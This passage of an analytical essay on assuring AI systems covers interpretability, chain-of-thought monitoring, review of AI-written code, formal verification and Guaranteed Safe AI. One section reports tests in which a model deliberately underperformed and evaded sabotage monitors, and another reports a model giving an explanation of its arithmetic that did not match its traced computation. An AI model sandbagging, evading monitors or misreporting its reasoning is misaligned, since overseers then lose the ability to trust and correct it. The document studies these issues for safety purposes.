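Readable models work best when the input is a table with a modest number of meaningful columns, as it is for bail and many medical risk scores. Rudin argues that in such cases people often wrongly assume a readable model will be less accurate, so a developer who wants to use a network should first have to show that a readable model does worse. For a valve with one pressure sensor, comparing the reading with 2.6 is enough. Detecting leaks with a camera is harder, because a single pixel means nothing alone. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but they still use a network to determine which parts count as similar.

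### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a more readable stand-in for parts of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the stand-in to trace which internal features led to an output, then altered those features in the real model to check the result.

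When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not match the computation they had traced.

This is much closer to review than a post-hoc formula is, because the researchers tested their account on the network itself. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each success explained a single response. A code reviewer can also establish that a program contains no maintenance command that holds the valve shut. To do the same for a network, researchers would have to account for all of it, which tracing one computation at a time doesn't do.

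### Reasoning written in words

Many recent LLMs write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text or have another model monitor it for signs of trouble. For example, if an agent advises on whether a pressure vessel may run, its chain of thought might show that it noticed an overdue inspection and decided to ignore it.

Such a record is valuable, but it covers only one run of the system. It is also useful only if it reflects what the model is doing, and the addition example shows that a model's account of its work can be wrong.

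OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls the decline in monitorability "substantial".

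These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, in that Astra stays within its authorised limits more reliably. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that reveals less in its reasoning will also draw fewer flags from any monitor that relies on that reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better behaviour.

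OpenAI itself concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The chain of thought may also become less informative. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat some of their internal processing without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

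### When code outgrows its readers

If an LLM writes the dozen lines of the valve program, engineers can review them as they always have. The difficulty comes with volume.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, it uses the 564 developers with at least three active months. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as the comparison group.

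Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. In the researchers' main estimate, AI accounts for a smaller increase, of about 1.46 times. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
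| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company merged most of the extra work, with its merge rate falling only from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. To He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out problems that are hidden or slower to appear.

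That caution is right, especially for critical software. Developers revert a change when somebody notices a problem, and nobody would have noticed the valve's counter until the fiftieth day. Reverts also can't show whether the code contains parts that nobody asked for. An approval without comment is also weak evidence for an assurance case, since the reviewer may have read every line or none. The company sells a customer-support platform, where many faults are easy to fix after release, so a stable revert rate may be all it needs.

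### What reviewers catch in AI-written code

Public repositories show a similar loss of human attention, though the overall figure can be misleading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no review. But in repositories that also had pull requests by people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no review. The paper's counts imply that a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. The human comments differed more, since about a quarter of those on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

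*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that the human review rate for AI pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Some maintainers also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. In projects that merge some work unreviewed, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found no review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing fewer test changes is a sensible way to ration attention, unless the project then relies on those tests to justify leaving other code unread.

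AI-written code is also not clearly worse on average. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted changes by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than changes by people, but developers may give agents easier work. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that the modifications are more often corrections. Merging is a weak sign of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found new problems. A minority of these were outright bugs, but those bugs were often severe.

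AI reviewers could make up for some of the missing human attention, and they are improving quickly. Yang and colleagues gave AI agents pull requests that had introduced real bugs, which people had found and fixed. Most of the bugs were probably in human-written code. On 1,000 tasks from public repositories, the best agent identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. The best agent also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging, so it would have caught many that the original checks missed. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

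That dependence on context matters for safety. In small experiments, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, although either should have been enough. Such code looks consistent to a reader who doesn't know the rule. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the planted bugs, depending on how much the code itself revealed.

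AI reviewers seem even weaker at judging whether something should be there at all. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on files of instructions for coding agents, comparing their comments with 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The best AI reviewer reproduced 3.9% of these concerns. The files are not program code, and Yang and colleagues warn that matching human comments is a poor test because an AI reviewer may make different but valid points. Still, many of the concerns were about missing or unjustified content, which is what a safety reviewer looks for when matching code to requirements.

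An AI reviewer can't be held accountable either, since it has no licence or job to lose. Open-source projects have started to adopt policies to deal with this. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these policies generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. However, a person can accept responsibility for code without reading it, and their signature is then not evidence that the code is safe.

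### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, mainly because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that one engineer supervised the translation of 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is not a neutral source.

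About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others reviewed it with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code would free memory while another part of the program was still using it. Sumner watched the process, corrected the instructions when something went wrong, and read "a lot of the code" himself beside the original. He could not have read it all, because the port added about a million lines, and reading them at 400 lines an hour would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

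Sumner merged the new version after it passed the existing test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million checks on one of the platforms. Users and developers still found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and carried out a necessary step. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the released version, so the step disappeared. A human comparing the two files could easily have missed it too.

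Another fault was easier to see. Claude had set a storage limit to 64, a value marked as a placeholder in the comment beside it. The original limit was 2,048, and with the lower one, large projects ran out of space. Any engineer who had read that line would have asked about it, but the AI reviewers and the tests both missed it.

Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the previous version that the new one fixes. The cloud company Prisma, an early customer, found that the port behaved better under its conditions than the stable release it had been testing, but added that the translated code still needed review. The port is good evidence that largely unread AI code can work well enough for a commercial product. It is much weaker evidence about critical software, because Sumner had a working program to copy and an enormous test suite to check the copy against, and a new control system would have neither.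 His team could also repair each fault after somebody ran into it. Whether tests can ever justify leaving critical code unread is a separate question.

### Keeping the critical part small

Nobody reads all of a large conventional system either. An airliner carries millions of lines of code, and no single person understands them all. If that is acceptable, objecting to a million lines written by Claude may seem unfair.

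Engineers handle large systems by partitioning them, or separating the parts so that a fault in one can't disturb another. Suppose one aircraft computer runs both flight control and a maintenance log. The operating system gives each program its own memory and share of processing time, and the hardware blocks each program from writing outside its memory. The log can then crash without affecting flight control. Engineers review flight control and the separation mechanism most strictly, and the log less closely. If they can't show that the separation works, under aviation guidance they must treat the log as strictly as flight control. The objection is right that much conventional code gets only light review, but in a well-designed system that code can't cause the worst accidents. If a conventional system lacks this separation, the objection is a reason to worry about that system too.

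AI-written code fits this approach well. An LLM can write a million lines of dashboards and reports for the plant, while engineers read every line of the valve program, which runs on a separate computer. They must also keep the coding agents away from that program, and written instructions are not enough. Early in the Bun port, copies of Claude disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes, and Sumner told them to stop using those commands. When he later needed to keep demanding tests apart, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system enforce limits on memory and processing.

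Engineers can put a neural network in its own partition and protect the rest of the system from its crashes, much as they already do with purchased software whose development they can't inspect. But they can't divide the network itself into a small critical part to read and a large harmless part to ignore, because its behaviour is spread across the weights. Partitioning also doesn't stop the network from sending a wrong answer to the rest of the system through a permitted connection. If a valve opens only when the network recognises a leak on camera, the network is critical however well it is isolated.

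Partitioning helps more if the network only advises and a small, readable program makes the critical decision. This is possible for the pressure valve because one sensor gives that program everything it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it often isn't possible for a self-driving car, because a separate program that guards against collisions also has to recognise other vehicles and may need a neural network to do so.

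## What can be proved about a neural network or about AI-written code?

Reviewers who cannot read a network may still be able to prove something about it. A test shows what a valve controller does at a single pressure, such as 2.61 bar, while a proof can cover every pressure from 2.6 bar upwards. When people say that nobody can prove an AI system safe, they may mean that no method of proof can exist, that the proof would take too long to compute, or that nobody can write down what to prove. Progress on one of these problems does little to solve the others.

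### Rice's theorem

The claim that no method can exist usually rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

To prove this, suppose there were a perfect checker for the behaviour "opens the valve whenever the reading reaches 2.6 bar". For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P to the end and then controls the valve correctly. The new program controls the valve correctly only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

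But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, or use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A trained network is an unusually easy case in this respect, because with fixed weights it performs a fixed number of operations and stops. If its only input is a 16-bit pressure reading, an engineer can run it on all 65,536 possible readings, which amounts to a proof if the arithmetic is repeatable.

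Even for an LLM, the possible cases are finite, because there is a limit on how much text it can read and, in practice, on how much it can write. But an LLM that chooses among 128,000 tokens can write about 10⁶⁵⁴ different answers of 128 tokens. Checking them all is impractical because of the computation required, not because of Rice's theorem.

### Splitting a network into cases

Most proofs about networks rely on the simple form of their units. A common type is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, and a tiny network computes how far their readings a and b disagree:

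y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

On a scale from 0 to 1, both readings lie between 0.4 and 0.6. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.3.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, works out the possible range of each step separately. The difference a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU gives at most 0.2 and their sum is at most 0.4. The engineer's claim is true, but this method can't prove it because it allows both units to reach 0.2 at once, which is impossible because a and b would each have to be larger than the other.

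Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination. If a is at least b, the second unit gives zero and y equals a − b, which is at most 0.2. If a is smaller than b, the first unit gives zero and y equals b − a, which is also at most 0.2. So y never exceeds 0.2, which proves the claim.

One split was enough here because both units depend on the same difference. In general, every unit may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

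Verification tools avoid most of these splits. A unit whose input stays positive over the whole range needs none. For the others, a tool can replace the bend in the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. When x is between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(x) is at most x/2 + 0.1. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (a − b)/2 + 0.1 + (b − a)/2 + 0.1 = 0.2

The terms in a and b cancel, which proves the claim without splitting. The best current tools compute straight-line bounds like these on GPUs and split only where the bounds are too loose.

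Verification is still hard in the worst case, however. Engineers can encode a logic puzzle as a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a tool that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle. Most computer scientists believe that no such tool exists. But the worst case is a poor guide to typical cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools in this annual contest solved all 100 of its puzzle networks, which had up to 100 true-or-false variables each.

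### From 300 units to 138 million parameters

The field's best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that could prove rules about these networks. One rule concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

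Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, then corrects the inconsistency, and splits into cases only when a unit needs repeated correction. Its queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

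The table shows selected results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition. A query counts as decided if the tool proved the property or found an input that breaks it.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Queries decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the instruction over ranges of aircraft positions | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Bounds on the estimate, and how it changes as sensor values shift | 62 of 62 |
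| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If the permitted change is small enough, most units in even a very large network never cross zero, so few need splitting. Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, are harder because they multiply varying quantities together, which straight lines approximate badly. The 61.5% success rate is also for a benchmark from which the organisers had deliberately removed the easy queries. Still, these transformers have only two or three layers, and an LLM with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger.

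A verifier is itself a program and can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the judges marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but that benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT had ten answers marked wrong elsewhere.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check unless the tool also writes it out for a separate program to inspect. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition.

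Many tools analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, and the rounding error depends on the order in which it adds them. For borderline counterexamples, the organisers had to specify one software version and run the network on a CPU, since another setup might have given a different verdict. An engineer relying on a proof therefore has to show that it also covers the arithmetic on the installed chip.

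### What a proof of robustness covers

Most of the image queries in the competition ask about local robustness. For a picture x to which the network gives the label c, the property is:

for every picture x′ in which each pixel value is within ε of its value in x, the network also gives the label c

For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, or one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Each picture has 3,072 values, and each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same. One proof therefore covers up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures (about 10¹⁴⁶⁶), far more than testing could ever check. Such a proof is a defence against an attacker who changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

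The proof doesn't show that the label is right. A network can robustly mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, and the proof then guarantees that it will make the same mistake on nearly identical pictures. The proof also doesn't apply to the next picture from the camera, which will almost certainly differ from x by more than one brightness level. Developers usually try to prove robustness for a sample of test pictures and report the share that passed. Whether that share will hold on the road is a statistical question.

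Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One competition included 100 queries about whether a network would still recognise an indoor object if the camera moved slightly or turned. The winning tool resolved 99 of them, but the example movement was 0.01 millimetres and the example rotation was 0.00025 degrees.

Proofs also become easier if developers train the network with proof in mind, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks trained this way classified 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the winning tool could prove robustness for 66.0% of the test set at an ε of 2/255. At 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%. Both networks made these errors with only ten kinds of object to tell apart, so a developer of a braking system would have good reason to prefer a more accurate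 network without the proof.

### Nobody can write down what a pedestrian is

Robustness is popular with researchers partly because they can state it without saying what is in the picture. But for a car, the requirement that matters is that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is in view. To prove this, engineers would need a formula that separates every possible picture with a pedestrian from every picture without one. The formula would have to cover people in wheelchairs, in carnival costumes or half hidden by a van. Engineers who had such a formula could use it in the car instead of the network.

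A proof that a medical network always gives the right diagnosis would also need a formal definition of the right diagnosis for every set of symptoms, and doctors disagree about many individual cases. Faster computers don't help with writing that definition. Requirements for ACAS Xu are easier to define because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is far away" as an inequality.

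Engineers can sometimes state part of what they want. For the valve, a useful property is that raising the pressure, with everything else unchanged, never closes an open valve. A network with this property could still open the valve far too late, but proving the property would rule out a whole class of strange behaviour.

Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates pictures. In one competition benchmark, the generator takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Tools can then prove statements about the taxiing controller over ranges of these four inputs, and nine tools decided all 60 queries. The proofs hold for every picture the generator can produce, but may not hold for real camera images, such as those taken at dusk in the rain.

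Deciding which inputs a proof should cover is even harder for language. A benchmark called safeNLP includes questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human, since the law may require an honest answer. Its designers collected rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A small network then had to classify every point in the box as the same kind of question. The two best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Yet a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

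### Probabilities for a single prompt

For LLMs, researchers have started with a smaller question. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) ask how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, given a set temperature, a maximum answer length and a particular judge that labels text as harmful. They tested open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are far larger than any in the verification competition.

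The possible answers form a tree in which each token branches into all the possible next tokens. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. If the first token has a probability of 1% and the next token, with a probability of 10%, completes a forbidden word, that branch adds 0.1% to the total. The total over the harmful branches found so far can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so it is a proven lower bound.

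To find harmful branches quickly, the researchers compare the model's internal numbers on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and use the average difference to decide which branches to explore first. If this guide is poor, the search wastes time and the bound stays low, but the bound is still correct.

In one test, researchers asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the ingredients of a bomb. They let it choose only among its ten most likely tokens at each step and used 1,000 tokens for the search. They proved that, at a temperature of 1, the probability of a harmful answer was at least four in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful answers, which by standard statistics gives an upper limit of 5.2% on that probability, with 95% confidence.

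The result can therefore show that a model is unsafe, if the proven probability exceeds what the operator can tolerate, but it can't show that a model is safe, because the upper limit comes from sampling and isn't proved. To prove an upper limit with the tree, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of harmless complete answers until hardly any probability was left. That is infeasible for long answers unless the model nearly always gives one of a few answers.

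The lower bounds can also be too small to matter. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar question about peaceful uses, the proven lower bound was about two in a hundred trillion, while sampling could only show that the probability was below about 26%. In both this test and the bomb test, responses were judged against a short list of forbidden words, which is easy to write as a specification but is a crude measure of harm.

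If an operator makes the model deterministic, running a prompt once shows the answer it will always get, so the operator no longer needs a probability for that prompt. But users will send prompts that nobody has tried. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend their method from single prompts to distributions of prompts, which is closer to what an operator needs.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according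 to the world model.

For the pressure vessel, the world model would be equations for how heat raises the pressure and how quickly an open valve lowers it. The specification might be that the pressure never exceeds 3 bar. The verifier would have to prove that, with the network controlling the valve, the specification holds for every starting pressure and rate of heating within stated limits. Nobody would need to understand the network's individual weights to rely on that proof.

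Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. If the equations assume a clean valve and the real one has corroded, the vessel can burst even though the proof is valid. Dickson thinks the gap between model and reality is much wider for the harms that worry people most, because they involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model accurately enough. Even a perfect model, he argues, would need precise measurements of the starting conditions. He also doubts that advanced AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

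Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". Because they have doubts about understanding machine learning, they prefer to assume that the AI component will sometimes fail and to build the rest of the system to tolerate its failures.

Supporters have reasonable answers to some of this. Dalrymple and colleagues claim a guarantee only relative to the world model. Conventional engineering has the same limitation, since the argument for an ordinary valve program also depends on assumptions about the sensor and the valve. A cautious world model can allow for a range of valve conditions instead of assuming a clean valve. Operators can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when they differ.

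These answers work well for a pressure vessel, because engineers have studied its physics for two centuries. They are much less convincing for a system that gives medical advice, because the world model would have to predict what patients do with the advice. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest where a guarantee would be most valuable.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. As of 2026, the working examples are still small. One benchmark in the verification competition, which has all three parts, uses a network to control a small drone that moves in two dimensions. To prove that the drone settles into stable flight, the tools have to show that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling. The two best tools decided all 80 queries, proving 68 and refuting 12. But the benchmark's world model is itself a small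 network that researchers trained to imitate the drone's physics, so the proofs don't show how closely a real drone would follow the model.

### An unproven author can write proven code

A proof about a program is valid no matter who wrote it. If an LLM writes the valve program together with a proof that it meets its specification, a separate checker can inspect every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter that the LLM is unreadable or might produce a different program on another run. The engineers have to trust the checker, which is much smaller than the LLM and must give the same result every time. In Lean, a widely used language for writing machine-checked proofs, a small core program checks every proof.

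Variation between runs even becomes useful. An LLM can attempt a proof a hundred times, and if the checker accepts one attempt, the 99 failures have wasted only computing time.

Checkers differ in how much they prove. Dantas and colleagues describe bounded model checking, in which a tool follows a program for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to search for inputs that break a stated property. This finds many bugs quickly, but a clean result only rules out violations within those steps. The valve program described earlier has a millisecond counter that returns to zero after 49.7 days, so a bounded check starting from power-on would have to follow more than four billion ticks to reach the fault.

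A technique called k-induction can cover runs of any length. The tool first checks that the property holds for the first k steps. It then considers any k consecutive steps in which the property holds, starting from any state, and tries to prove that it also holds at the next step. The possible starting states include one where the counter is about to return to zero, so the proof fails there and the engineer learns about the fault without waiting 50 days.

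Such proofs often need an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a loop. For the valve, an invariant might be that the latest pressure reading is never more than a tenth of a second old. Finding good invariants used to take experts a lot of time. Dantas and colleagues report that LLMs can now suggest them to the ESBMC checker. A wrong suggestion is harmless because the checker tests each invariant before using it.

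Proofs took a lot of work before LLMs could help write them. seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years, most of it spent on the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) measured how often LLMs could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, using more than 12,000 specifications, mostly for short programs. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic prover, on 44% in Verus, which checks Rust code, and on 27% in Lean. On an easier Dafny task, where the program already existed and only the proof was missing, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Today's models are probably better, but results on short programs are weak evidence of how well they could prove a large control system correct.

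Mathematics offers similar evidence. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a system from Harmonic did so for five of the six at the 2025 Olympiad. Mathematicians didn't have to trust either system's reasoning, because Lean had checked the proofs. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, and a mistake there could have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

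Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, does not produce proofs that an independent checker could verify. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, which wrote the program. It decided 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition, and the judges found no wrong answers. That impressive record is a reason to trust the tool's results, as it would be for any other program. But Vibecheck's 1,947 claims to have proved a property rest on that record and on agreement with other tools. If it wrote out proofs for an independent checker, trust in those claims would not depend on who wrote the program.

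### When the specification is wrong

A proof takes the specification as given. It would therefore miss mistakes like those behind many of the control-system incidents that the IEC cites.

A specification may be too weak. For example, a program can satisfy "If the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, open the valve" by always keeping the valve open, which vents hot gas at normal pressure. An LLM searching for anything the checker will accept may well find such a solution. It may also add an assumption, such as that the pressure never exceeds 2.5 bar, that makes the proof easy but worthless. The engineers should therefore write the specification themselves, or at least prevent the LLM from changing it, and have the checker list every assumption the proof uses.

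Proven software can also fail outside the part that the proof covers. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They traced these bugs to false assumptions, mostly about how the proven code interacted with the unproven code around it. They found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

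Reviewers can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions instead of the code, which helps a great deal if an LLM has written a million lines. How much reading this saves depends on the length of the specification. The specification of a sorting program fits in two lines (the output is in order, and it contains the same items as the input), while seL4's main specification is more than half as long as its code. Many programs, such as the dashboards in a plant's control room, have no formal specification.

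Engineers can test a specification before relying on it by running the checker on programs they know are bad. If the checker accepts a program that never closes the valve, the specification needs another requirement.

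## Why judge an AI system by its results rather than its workings?

Defenders of AI argue that a machine with a better record than human professionals should not have to show anything more. Hospitals accept doctors on their training, examinations and record, even though the same doctor may read the same scan differently on different days. Airlines and courts rely on pilots and judges in much the same way.

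### Is it a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that regulators expect more openness from algorithms than any person could provide. They criticise a 2018 report in which a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in medicine, law and finance, even if these were less accurate.

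People can't fully explain their own decisions. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds, partly because the applicant is well dressed, and afterwards cite her income, sincerely believing that it was the reason.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels at which we can explain behaviour. Suppose a judge refuses bail. A physical explanation would describe the chemistry of her brain, and a design explanation would describe how the parts of her brain process information. An intentional explanation would describe her beliefs and aims, for example that she believed the defendant had missed two court dates and wanted him to turn up for trial. Courts ask only for the third kind. Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask for the same kind of explanation from algorithms: a short account of the few factors that explain why the system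 recommended refusing bail instead of granting it. They support a legal right to an explanation, and object only to treating a description of the inner workings as the ideal explanation.

This argument is persuasive about what to tell a defendant. It is less useful to the owner of a pressure vessel, who needs to know how often the valve will stay shut. He couldn't learn that from a statement of reasons, whether it came from a person or a machine.

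A judge's reasons also matter after she has given them. If she refuses bail because of missed court dates, the next defendant's lawyer can quote her, and an appeal court can overrule her if the reason is a bad one. A model's stated reason does not constrain its next output in this way. But a reproducible model is easier to question than a judge in one respect. A tester can give it the same file with a different address thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas nobody can do this with a judge and have her decide afresh each time.

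### Familiar mistakes and strange ones

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that this makes their decisions comparable to an AI's. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, much the same in everyone, and safe. His extreme example is an AI that finds a strange way to carry out its instructions and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human manager would do. His more ordinary worry is that AI will discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

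Hill's point matters for examinations. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and has no need to check whether she would recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume, because practically everyone who can see well enough to drive would. He tests the few things that learners tend to get wrong and assumes the rest.

An examination that separates good doctors from bad ones may be a poor guide to an AI model that gets the same mark, because the model may lack abilities the examiner takes for granted. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a riddle in which a surgeon, explicitly identified as a boy's father, says he can't operate on his son. A child who listened to the riddle could say how the surgeon was related to the boy, but an LLM answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the right answer to an older riddle, many versions of which were in the LLM's training text.

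Strange errors are also hard for supervisors to catch. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a monitoring system that flags sharp departures from normal but misses a slow drift that would worry an experienced analyst. Supervisors who are busy, or who have often seen the system be right, tend to approve its outputs without checking them. According to the paper, oversight works best when the operator has time to check and can judge the output independently.

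Defenders can reply that testers can design tests around the failings of machines and make them far longer than any person could sit through. Zerilli and colleagues add that machine bias is often easier to correct than human bias. People seldom give up a racial prejudice when shown evidence against it, but if a system rejects passport photos of Asian applicants, its developers can add more Asian faces to its training data.

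Both replies are fair, but testers can only write tests for failures they have thought of. Testing on cases drawn at random from real use also exposes unforeseen failures, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. It is therefore likely to miss rare failures, which matter most in a critical role.

### One fault in every copy

People make similar kinds of mistakes, but mostly at different times. AI models can differ greatly from one another, as Hill stresses, but all copies of one model share its faults.

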